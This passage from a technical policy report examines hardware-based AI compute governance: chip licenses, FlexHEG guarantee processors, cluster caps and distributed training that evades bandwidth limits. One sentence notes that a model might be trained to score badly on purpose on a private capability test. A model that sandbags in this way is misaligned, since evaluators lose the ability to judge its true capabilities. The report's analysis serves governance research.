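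Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no link to outside networks, because they do classified work or hold valuable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for licenses delivered on physical media and for manual check-ins. The type of license determines what such a site must reveal.

Licenses with serial numbers can work even if the site sends data out only once. In Petrie's 2024 scheme, the owner collects the chips' IDs and sends them to the regulator, by email in the simplest case. The IDs never change, so after that the site only needs to receive licenses. The licenses aren't secret, so a satellite could broadcast them to a dish that can't transmit. But the regulator then has no proof that the chips have used their old licenses. If it requires signed usage reports to prevent hoarding, data has to leave the site again.

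Nonces must leave the site at every renewal. For a site with 20,000 chips, batching would shrink the file from 3.2 gigabytes to 640 kilobytes. It would also make it much harder to hide a message in the file, because the site's own computers would calculate the fingerprints, and a rigged chip could influence only a few bits of each fingerprint by trying many nonces.

A satellite link could carry nonces out within seconds, but it would put a transmitter inside a site whose owner wanted no connection at all. A courier avoids the transmitter but takes longer. If the round trip takes two days, each chip must have more than two days of licensed work left when the courier leaves. For 100,000 chips, two days' work is 6.9×10²⁴ FLOP, and allowing for delays at the gate or the airport requires a larger reserve. The sites whose owners most want isolation would therefore need the longest licenses, and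 some of them are military sites that a treaty partner would be least willing to trust with extra time.

### Grace periods and emergency licenses

Film players have also had grace periods, which let a device keep working for a while when something has gone wrong. According to Microsoft's *Time Restrictions*, a device whose clock has lost the time can estimate it from the last secure time on record and keep playing for a set number of hours. The same rules allow a license to become disabled or delete itself if someone turns the clock back, though both responses are off by default.

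If chips can run at full speed during a grace period, it has the same effect as a longer license. A one-day license with three days' grace gives 100,000 chips four days' work, or 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP, and an owner who planned to cheat would plan to use all four days. If the chips ran at a tenth of their speed during the grace period, the total would be only 4.5×10²⁴ FLOP. Essential services could keep running slowly, but the extra time would be nearly useless for training.

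Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective fallback, called a baseline ruleset. When a license expires, the chip keeps working, but only in ways the authority has permanently allowed. It might run in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or run a model the authority has signed as safe. A hospital could then keep using its approved model through an outage, while a large training run would stop. They also suggest that most chips that serve finished models might run this way all the time, without an operating license.

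This permanence is also dangerous. The authority can't reliably force owners to update a baseline ruleset, so a loophole could stay open for as long as the chips last. It also couldn't withdraw approval from a model that turned out years later to be harmful.

An emergency license would be a full license that the owner holds in advance and uses only if the issuer fails. With serial numbers, the issuer can sign licenses early and leave them in a safe at the site. With nonces, it can't sign them early because the chip hasn't yet generated the number that the license must match. The site would need its own signing device, and anyone who seized the building might be able to make unlimited licenses. Licenses in a safe are less dangerous because their number is fixed. An inspector could seal the safe, but would discover a broken seal only at the next visit, when the chips might already have used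 the licenses.

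## What do flexible hardware-enabled guarantees add to a simple license?

A simple license limits how much work a chip does but not what kind, so a licensed chip will run a forbidden training job until its allowance runs out. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add rules about the work itself. For example, a chip might stop training a model that had failed a safety test, or refuse to send a finished model to an unprotected computer.

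Each accelerator would get a *guarantee processor*, a small auxiliary computer that checks the accelerator's work against the rules. An *interlock* on the accelerator's data path would let the guarantee processor inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and block them if necessary. A sealed enclosure around all of this hardware would erase its secret keys if somebody tried to break in.

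Because the interlock works from outside, it can treat the accelerator as a black box. Petrie and Aarne expect this to make the design easier to adapt to new accelerators, and the chipmaker would have to disclose less about how its chip works. But the interlock can confirm only which instructions went in, not whether the accelerator carried them out faithfully, so the guarantee processor would have to repeat some of the work to check.

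### Checking the work without revealing it

Auditors could check a training run by reading detailed logs, but few developers would show those to a rival government. A guarantee processor would inspect the run inside the enclosure and release only a signed result. But it is hard to get a small processor to recognize a forbidden workload.

The hardware could look for signs of a forbidden workload in power use, memory use and traffic between chips. Developers would not have to change how they work, but a cheat could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed, and an honest developer whose workload failed might have to reveal it to prove that it was allowed. Another option is to restrict developers to a limited set of programming commands, which makes checks more reliable but forces developers to change how they work.

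Petrie and Aarne would put the most ambitious research into a third method, in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or sending the result to another chip. The guarantee processor records these declarations and repeats a random sample of the calculations. Ideally it would be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could repeat roughly one operation in 192. For a developer who falsely declared 1,000 operations, the chance of escaping every check would be:

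**(1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%**

That is a strong deterrent, provided the developer can't predict the sample or feed the processor false data. The volume of records is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten small programs a second and that each program takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records every second. Ten a second looks far too low, since accelerators often run hundreds or thousands of such programs a second during training. The guarantee processors would have to summarize the records as they collect them.

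With a reliable record, chips could enforce detailed rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting training to datasets that auditors have approved, or letting the largest models run only on other FlexHEG devices with their safeguards in place. Chips could also test a model at intervals during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. The evaluator wouldn't see the model, the developer wouldn't see the questions, and both would learn only the score. Petrie and colleagues say a prototype of such a private test exists, using *confidential computing*, a feature of some current chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator.

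Keeping a test private does not make it more accurate, and a developer might train a model to score badly on purpose. Other rules depend on facts that no chip can observe, such as a user's intent. A model that searches software for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

A simple license could achieve some of this if people did the checking. Petrie and Aarne describe a version where owners send auditors evidence of how they used their chips, and the authority renews licenses only if the evidence is satisfactory. That might need no new hardware. But the auditors might learn more about the developer's work than they would with a guarantee processor, and unlike the processor, they couldn't stop a forbidden run at once.

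### Four ways to fit it

| Method | Security | Access to the workload | Dependence on the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Best, especially inside the chip, where signals are hard to alter | Potentially complete | High, because the chipmaker must change the design |
| Retrofitted part | Weaker, because an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip | Depends on where it connects | Lower, but data-center operators must cooperate |
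| Firmware update | Limited to protections the chip already has | Potentially complete | High, because the manufacturer must sign the update |
| Software on the host computer | Weakest against physical attack | The code and data loaded for the job | Low, if the chips already support confidential computing |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Implementing it in firmware would be faster, and the chips may already have suitable processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some of them run a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. However, these cores are part of a proprietary chip, so outsiders would find it hard to confirm that the cores did only what the published rules required.

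Software is the quickest option, but it can only verify. It can produce a signed record of a training run but can't stop a developer from starting the next one with different software that keeps no record.

### Why the network card?

For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network card. A large training run must send data between servers through many of these cards, so a modified card could block the run as well as observe it. The server's management module would be easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

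Operators also have experience with using network cards in this way. Amazon's Nitro system, which is in commercial use, relies on them to keep customers' virtual machines apart, and Amazon fits its own cards to Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Modern cards have programmable processors and encryption hardware. They also handle much less data than an interlock closer to the chip would. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic at different points:

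| Position of the interlock | Data per second on an H100 | Share of computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | about 11% |
| On the fast links between chips | 900 gigabytes | about 3% |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | about 0.5% |

But the network card is cheaper partly because so much traffic bypasses it. In a 72-chip rack, the accelerators exchange data over their own fast links, not through the card. This gap is tolerable for limits on scale, because 72 reference chips would need about 11 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, though the newer chips in these racks would be faster. It matters much more for rules about content, because one rack is enough to adapt an existing model to a forbidden purpose.

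The card could partly make up for this by reading the accelerators' memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those readings, and that Nvidia's confidential computing, as it stood in 2025, blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia has since extended the feature to encrypt all the connections among the 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026. This helps developers protect their models, but it probably makes a third party's card more dependent on Nvidia's cooperation. Large cloud companies would also have to replace network equipment they designed themselves, which Petrie and Aarne think is possible but costly.

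### Rules for everyone, licenses for one owner

A regulator can refuse to renew an operating license for a single owner, but a *ruleset* is normally the same for every device. If it forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, that limit applies to every owner of the hardware, including the states that wrote the ruleset.

This protects owners from being singled out, but a ruleset can respond only to what the chip can detect, so an authority that wants to act on a failed audit or a theft still needs licenses. A scheme could combine the two by letting everyone do ordinary work under the ruleset and requiring a license only for very large runs.

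Rulesets would expire like licenses, so owners couldn't ignore a new rule by never installing it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update perhaps every three months. Whoever approves the updates could therefore shut down all the chips by withholding approval, which is one reason the FlexHEG reports recommend joint approval by several parties.

Some rules look general but give an authority power over individual owners. For example, a chip might work only if a trusted server answers its signal quickly enough to show that the chip is in a permitted country. Whoever runs the server could then disable a particular chip by not answering its signals. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous so that the server can't tell which chip sent them.

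The baseline ruleset, which defines the uses that remain permanently allowed when a license or ruleset expires, has been compared to a bill of rights. It is hard to decide how much the baseline should allow. If it allows too much, the authority has little influence left, and if it allows too little, the chip is almost useless to its owner. A baseline that permits small clusters must also restrict how much data leaves them, or an owner could join many small clusters into a big one. The parties would also have to agree on who can add approved workloads, because a state that could approve its own could exempt itself from the rules.

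The original idea left even less to an authority's discretion. Dalrymple, who developed the concept, described it in the talk *flexHEG* (2025) as hardware that its owner could trust and that contained no hidden channel for surveillance. The chips would enforce an agreed ruleset by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably couldn't work like this. Some rules need information from outside the chip, and new tamper protections would need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of chips and owners.

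### How rivals could check the hardware

With a shared design, two rival states would each worry that the other might have a secret way around the rules, or a secret way to spy on or disable foreign chips.

Publishing the design would let both sides look for hidden functions. Engineers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. But experts can miss a deliberate weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. They propose that designers justify every choice to the other side's experts, or that both sides design the most sensitive parts together from scratch.

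The factory might also build something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, test them thoroughly and photograph the circuits of some in fine detail. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of:

**1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

If 10,000 devices have been altered, enough for a large training run, the probability that inspectors find at least one is above 99.99%. With ten altered devices, it is only 1%, and a thief might need only one to steal a model. This assumes that inspectors would recognize an altered device.

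Another option is to use several guarantee processors from different makers. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with one processor from each of two rival blocs, which locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too, but either maker could sabotage the chip by making its processor disagree. They also suggest using three processors and a majority vote, so that controlling the result would take two dishonest makers. With either design, both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

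These methods would work best together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The paper proposes avoiding shared processors. A gateway would compute fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center, and light-splitting components in the cables would let each side use its own equipment to check the other's. Auditors could later ask for the data behind any fingerprint.

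The gateway would make it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret training run, but it wouldn't stop the run. Someone could also hide about 40 megabits of data per second in the ordinary answers of models running on a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway has so far run only in simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

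### Targets and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne set rough limits on how much FlexHEG could add to the cost of a data center: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. For a $1 billion data center, the lowest limit is $10–20 million. These are estimates of what buyers might tolerate, and nobody has yet shown that a manufacturer could meet them. Duplicate processors would make that harder, raising the overhead from 5% to 10% in Aarne and Petrie's example.

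The other main target was deployment by 2027, in time for the many data centers that companies had planned to build from 2025 to 2030. Petrie and Aarne's development plan would cost $10–100 million, and its estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work before integration. They thought deployment might follow in two to four years if integration went smoothly, which from April 2025 means 2027 at the earliest. The main funding round for the idea was much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine recommended grants totaling $4.1 million.

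The known prototypes test separate parts of the design. One measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which could help to identify its workload. In August 2025, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at BSides Las Vegas, presented tests of a small explosive charge meant to destroy a GPU when someone tampers with it. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others failed, and the charge was not yet connected to tamper sensors.

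*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still described FlexHEG as a proposal. The commercial features it might build on also have gaps. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and chipmakers' security models still exclude physical attacks. A partial firmware version could perhaps arrive in 2027, but a complete system in large data centers by then looks very unlikely.

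## How could chips refuse to join a cluster that is too large?

The US government tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, also asked companies to suggest technical ways to stop controlled chips from working "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items". It could then exempt chips with such a limit from the controls.

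The bureau described one possible design, a product containing up to 256 AI accelerators with fast connections to one another, plus ordinary processors and network cards. A limit would keep it "from communicating outside the product or set beyond 1 GB/s". Limiting traffic in one direction, in or out, would be enough. The devices in the set would recognize one another by cryptographic signatures, using private keys held in tamperproof hardware. The bureau thought such chips could still do small and medium training runs, but not train large models with dangerous capabilities. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of cost, timing and demand.

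The rule's wording supports reading the limit of 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) as a total for all 256 accelerators rather than a limit for each one, because it restricts what leaves the "product or set". Each accelerator's share would then be about 4 megabytes per second. An unrestricted product of the same size, with one 400-gigabit network card per accelerator, could send 12,800 GB/s.

### Slow exits and closed lists

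The bureau's example combines two methods. A *bandwidth limit* slows all traffic leaving a group of chips, whatever its destination. A *fixed set* has a list of members, and each chip uses cryptographic identity to refuse fast connections with any chip not on the list. Both are needed because a bandwidth limit alone wouldn't stop an owner from adding chips inside the group, and members of a fixed set could still exchange data with outsiders over the ordinary network if their bandwidth weren't limited.

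Broken chips are a problem for fixed sets. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, according to figures quoted in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, a set of 256 chips would have a failure about every eight days. Many failures don't require a new chip, but some do, and the replacement won't be on the list. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to add it. Every set will shrink over time unless replacements can be added, but an attacker could try to use the same procedure to add chips that don't belong.

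O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which a regulator could raise or lower for each owner. The chips would check the cap from time to time and cut their connections if it had been lowered. Their cap limits how many other chips each chip can communicate with. It also has to limit the size of the whole connected group, because in some common arrangements each chip sends data to one neighbor and receives it from another. Ten thousand chips could train a model together this way with only two neighbors each.

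No single chip has information about the whole cluster. A switch or network card has information only about the devices directly connected to it, and a server's main processor may have little information about anything beyond its own server. Cluster-management software tracks the whole cluster, but the owner runs that software and could give the chips false information.

### Using encryption to keep other chips out

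If chips encrypt everything they send, whoever controls the keys can decide which chips work together. A chip outside the group might still receive the data, but couldn't read it. Petrie and Aarne designed a procedure for this as part of FlexHEG, in which a guarantee processor checks each accelerator's traffic. It exists only on paper and has seven steps:

1. The owner declares a map of the cluster, showing which devices will send data to which others.
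2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains those devices' public keys, either from an outside authority that must approve the connections or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random *session key*, which it will use to encrypt everything it sends.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient, using that recipient's public key, and sends it.
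6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The choice in step 3 determines whether the procedure limits the size of a cluster. An outside authority can look at the whole map and refuse a job with 10,001 chips, or approve it for a limited time or at a limited speed. The local table protects the data from eavesdroppers but doesn't require anyone's approval, so it limits the cluster only if it has few entries. A table with 256 entries would work much like a fixed set. The chipmaker would normally supply the table, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that rival states could each monitor the factory and publish their own table, so that others could compare the tables.

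Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, which saves work because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But it also means that an attacker who breaks into one chip obtains the session keys of every chip that sends to it, and can read their traffic or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a fingerprint of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries. Some network switches add numbers together as data passes through, and these would need guarantee processors too, because otherwise they would receive only encrypted data that they couldn't add.

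Encryption adds the overhead that Petrie and Aarne estimated for an interlock, about 3% of an H100's computing power on the fast links between chips. They assume about 75 operations per byte:

**900×10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ 1.98×10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 3.4%**

Dedicated circuits could do this work instead of the accelerator, and the H100 already has such circuits for its connection to the rest of the server.

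Encryption can't seal a group completely, because the owner must be able to export the finished model. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could also pass data through a server's main processor to chips in another group, and suggest adding a delay to that route. A few compromised chips might be enough to connect two groups, since the groups need to exchange only their averaged results. A cluster cap therefore works only if a training run needs to send more data between groups than the small amount that can leave each one.

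### The A800 and H800

Nvidia has already sold chips with reduced connection speeds. The US export controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China. Both exchanged data at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 for the original A100 and 900 for the original H100. Both could do the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the originals.

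Owners could still connect any number of H800s despite the slower links, and the network cards between servers ran at full speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Rahman puts the run at 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. To work around the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers designed the software to send the data for each word fragment to no more than four servers and to use 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage communication.

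The October 2023 rule dropped connection speed as a test and brought both chips under the controls. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that halving link speed won't stop a capable team. It is much weaker evidence about the far tighter limit of 1 GB/s for 256 chips.

### What 1 GB/s does to a training run

A worked example shows how much depends on the frequency of communication. Suppose that a company has many groups of 256 reference chips, and each group holds a full copy of a model with 100 billion parameters. In each training step, a group processes a million tokens (words or word fragments) and calculates a *gradient*, which says how to adjust every parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the calculation lasts:

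**6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ ÷ (256 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 seconds**

The groups must then average their gradients. At two bytes per parameter, each group's gradient is 200 GB. In a *ring exchange*, the groups pass pieces of their gradients around a circle, adding them up along the way, and then pass the totals around. Each group sends almost twice the size of its gradient, or about 400 GB.

| Limit | Groups synchronize | Exchange time | Average time per step |
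|---|---|---|---|
| None | every step | under 0.1 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| 1 GB/s per chip | every step | 1.6 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| 1 GB/s per group | every step | 400 seconds | 406 seconds |
| 1 GB/s per group | every 500 steps | 400 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

If the limit applied to each chip, training would be about 27% slower, which a determined company could accept. The bureau's limit for the whole group makes ordinary training, which synchronizes at every step, 69 times slower. But if the groups synchronize only once every 500 steps, the 400 seconds each synchronization takes average out to 0.8 seconds per step, and training is only 14% slower.

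An owner could reduce the delay further by having the groups send their gradients to an ordinary server, which would average them and return the result. Each group would then send 200 GB instead of 400. The proposed rule would not restrict the server, because it contains no AI accelerators. The groups could also continue training during the exchange, so the chips might hardly wait.

At this speed, forty groups, or 10,240 chips, could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 32 days instead of 28. Whether the resulting model would be as good depends on how well training works when the groups rarely communicate.

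### Training with little communication

The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compares it with the last shared version. The groups average these differences and use the result to update the shared version, from which they all start the next round. In the original experiments, on small models, eight groups synchronized every 500 steps and produced a model that performed about as well as one trained with constant communication.

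DiLoCo reduced the total traffic, but the groups still sent it all at once and had to wait. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for groups to keep pace with one another. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups. The program runs on ordinary processors, like the averaging server in the example.

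In one test, eight groups trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a model trained in the usual way. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Results were also close for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

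These models are small by current standards. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the tested settings would slightly exceed the bureau's limit. Douillard and colleagues divided each model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step. In the example, a fragment would be 8.3 GB, so each group would need to send about 1.4 GB/s. Synchronizing half as often would bring the rate under the limit.

Google has also used the method between distant sites. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that one run had finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. According to Blockchain News, the model had 12 billion parameters, and the company trained it across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. That is 0.25–0.6 GB/s, which is below the bureau's limit.

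The largest decentralized runs have been outside Google. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. The model was "broadly competitive" with conventionally trained models of similar size. Rahman reports that the participants compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that their chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the developers of another variant, DiLoCoX, who had trained a 107-billion-parameter model on clusters connected at 1 gigabit per second, an eighth of the bureau's limit. Pluralis, a company that develops such methods, trained a much smaller model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world.

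| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo tests | up to 9 billion | 8 groups | about 1% of usual bandwidth | matched normal training on benchmarks |
| Google's regional run | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | changing participants | ordinary internet | competitive with similar models |
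| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | separate clusters | 1 gigabit per second | training converged |
| Pluralis | 7.5 billion | over 1,700 consumer cards | ordinary internet | run completed |

None of these runs used nearly as much total compute as frontier training runs. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than centralized ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concluded that it was unclear how far such methods could keep up. The gap has since narrowed. Covenant-72B took 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about 140 times less than the 6.6×10²⁵ that Rahman cites for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, though the frontier has advanced since then.

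Large developers also have ordinary reasons to improve these methods, because a single site may not have enough electricity for their biggest runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across many data centers. Rahman's summary of the study gives 23 sites and 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The study suggests that research on training across separate sites will continue whether or not anyone wants to get around a cluster cap. It isn't evidence about training over 1 GB/s connections, because a company would build very fast connections for such a run.

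### How much efficiency is lost?

When groups train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the average of several good copies may not be a good model. The groups therefore need more computation to reach the same quality. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that supports strict limits on AI), built a simulator to estimate this loss of efficiency.

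In the simulated runs, long gaps between synchronizations reduced useful computation by only 2–10%, and heavy compression reduced it by about 1%. The number of groups training separate copies of the model mattered most. Runs with two small groups kept about 80% of their useful computation, while a run with 34 groups kept only 37%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training over a fast home internet connection cost about three times as much as training in one place.

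If the 37% also applied to the forty groups in the example, they would need nearly three months to match what a single cluster does in 28 days. That is a substantial delay, but a company or state that wanted the model badly enough could wait or buy more chips. The estimate is also uncertain, because Rahman extrapolated the main penalties from experiments with at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulator's original assumptions.

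Rahman concludes that cluster limits alone do not prevent distributed training, but makes an exception for fixed sets because they would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs. A fixed set would do this only if it cut off outside traffic completely. RAND's version and the bureau's example would only slow that traffic, and DiLoCo was designed for slow connections.

### A limit on the model instead of the run

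Fixed sets could still limit the size of the model. With DiLoCo and similar methods, every group holds a complete copy of the model, so it must fit in one group's memory. Macrocosmos, which is developing an alternative, calls this a structural limit of runs like Covenant-72B in its post *Orion-100B*. Each participant in that run had to provide eight of Nvidia's B200 chips at about $50 an hour.

Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which holds the model, its gradient and the optimizer's records. A set of 256 H100s has 20,480 GB of memory, enough to train a model of up to about 1.3 trillion parameters, so a set that large would barely restrict model size. Sixteen H100s could train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters, but they could still run a finished model of around a trillion, because a compressed model needs only about one byte per parameter. A small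 set would therefore restrict training much more than the use of finished models.

To train a larger model, an owner would have to split each copy between groups, and a bandwidth limit makes that much harder. For every token, one group would have to send the other about 10,000 intermediate results, or 20 kilobytes. For a step of a million tokens, the groups would have to send 20 GB in each direction, which takes 20 seconds at 1 GB/s, longer than the calculation itself. They can't delay this exchange for 500 steps, because the second group has nothing to work on until the results arrive. They could compress the results, but Rahman's simulator includes a loss of quality from compression.

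Developers can get around part of this limit too, because training no longer consists only of processing a fixed set of documents. Epoch AI notes that much of the compute in a very large run would probably go into generating synthetic data and practice attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. This work is easier to divide, because each group of chips needs only to receive the latest version of the model and send back text, which takes up very little space. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, as it could under the bureau's example, the new versions could arrive at full speed.

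### What would a tighter limit cost other users?

A regulator might respond by lowering the bandwidth limit, but the new limit would have to be roughly 2,000 times stricter than the bureau's to stop the run reliably. If the groups in the example synchronized every 500 steps and compressed each 200 GB update 150-fold, they would have to send only 1.3 GB every 49 minutes, or about half a megabyte per second for 256 chips. The two methods might not combine this well in practice, but a reliable limit would have to assume that they could.

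At 1 GB/s, most companies that only run finished models would barely notice the limit. If each of the 256 chips generates 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the whole group sends out about 1 megabyte per second, a thousandth of the limit. Video would need far more, but 1 GB/s is enough for about 1,600 streams at 5 megabits per second. Loading a new 200 GB model would take over three minutes if the limit applied to incoming data, and almost no time if it didn't.

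At half a megabyte per second, the group couldn't send out even text answers at full speed. A developer who had legally trained a 200 GB model inside the group would need more than four days to move it elsewhere. Some developers might welcome the limit as protection against theft, but few would accept it for all their chips.

Even a 1 GB/s limit would slow scientific computing. A climate or fluid simulation divides space into cells, and what happens in each cell depends on its neighbors. Suppose each chip handles a billion cells, with 40 bytes of data per cell, and each group of 256 chips simulates one large cube. At every step, the group must send the data for the cells on the cube's six faces to neighboring groups. Sending this data, nearly 10 GB, would take about 10 seconds at 1 GB/s, while the calculation itself might take a tenth of a second. Unlike the copies of an AI model, the groups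 can't work separately for 500 steps and then average their results, because weather moves from one cube to the next. The limit could make such a simulation about 100 times slower while reducing an AI developer's training speed by only 14%.

Simulations that fit within one set of chips would be unaffected, and a regulator could exempt trusted laboratories. But Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing.

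### How supporters respond

Some supporters would use cluster limits for a narrower purpose. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposed letting companies in countries with a high risk of smuggling import only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a permit, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as fixed sets or bandwidth limits. The proposal built on export rules from January 2025 that the US government later said it would withdraw. Burga would not have relied on such chips in China or Russia, where a government could help owners defeat the limits, and warned that some mechanisms might take years of research. A limit that makes training three times less efficient could be a real obstacle for a buyer with at most 1,700 chips a year, but would mostly be an expense for a state with a million chips.

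Rahman would keep limits on clusters but add other ways to find the people who evade them. Distributed training needs more chips and sites than centralized training, so it also needs more suppliers and staff. A register of chips with location checks could reveal missing hardware, and rewards for whistleblowers could encourage the many people who install and maintain that hardware to report it. Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections and a rule requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the threshold. The memory rule would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP by about 50%. Rahman considers whistleblower programs much less effective against a state, because one country's program cannot easily reach people who work for another government abroad.

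These measures would help investigators find a forbidden run, but the chips still wouldn't refuse to join it. Some supporters of hardware controls doubt networking limits for the same reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favors licenses and FLOP quotas, calls the long-term usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable", as quoted by Ansari. Older chips are another gap because they have no such limits, and Google's method can combine different generations of chips in one run.

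O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens licenses, because a chip needs its license wherever it is and however slowly it communicates. But an ordinary license doesn't record which run the chip is working on. To limit a run spread over forty groups of chips, the chips would have to add up the FLOP that all the groups had used to train the model.

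## Could chips count and cap the computation in a single training run?

A per-run cap depends on all the computation that has gone into a model so far, including work done on other chips months earlier. One chip's own work does not reveal that total, because its multiplications look the same on the first day of a run as on the last. A cluster cap, by contrast, depends only on what is connected now, and chips that share a network can identify one another.

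An owner can therefore hide a large run by dividing it. The parts could run one after another on the same chips, or at the same time at sites that rarely exchange data. The owner could also give each part a different name. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who reports that 80% of a data center is answering users and 20% is training, when the whole data center is working on one model. They also warn that a developer could report the stages of one run as several unrelated runs.

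### Why a smaller cluster isn't enough

Even a cluster cap ten times tighter than the earlier example of 10,000 chips leaves room for a large run. In a year, 1,000 reference chips can do:

**1,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 3.15×10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP**

That is above the EU's threshold. To keep a year-long run under 10²⁴ FLOP, a regulator would have to limit clusters to about 80 chips, or ten servers of eight. A cap that low would hinder many university groups and small companies with no interest in frontier models.

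Few developers would choose to train for a whole year, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons to avoid runs longer than about nine months. But a nine-month limit would raise the number only to about 105 chips, and a developer who can't get a larger cluster has more reason to accept a longer run.

### A count that travels with the data

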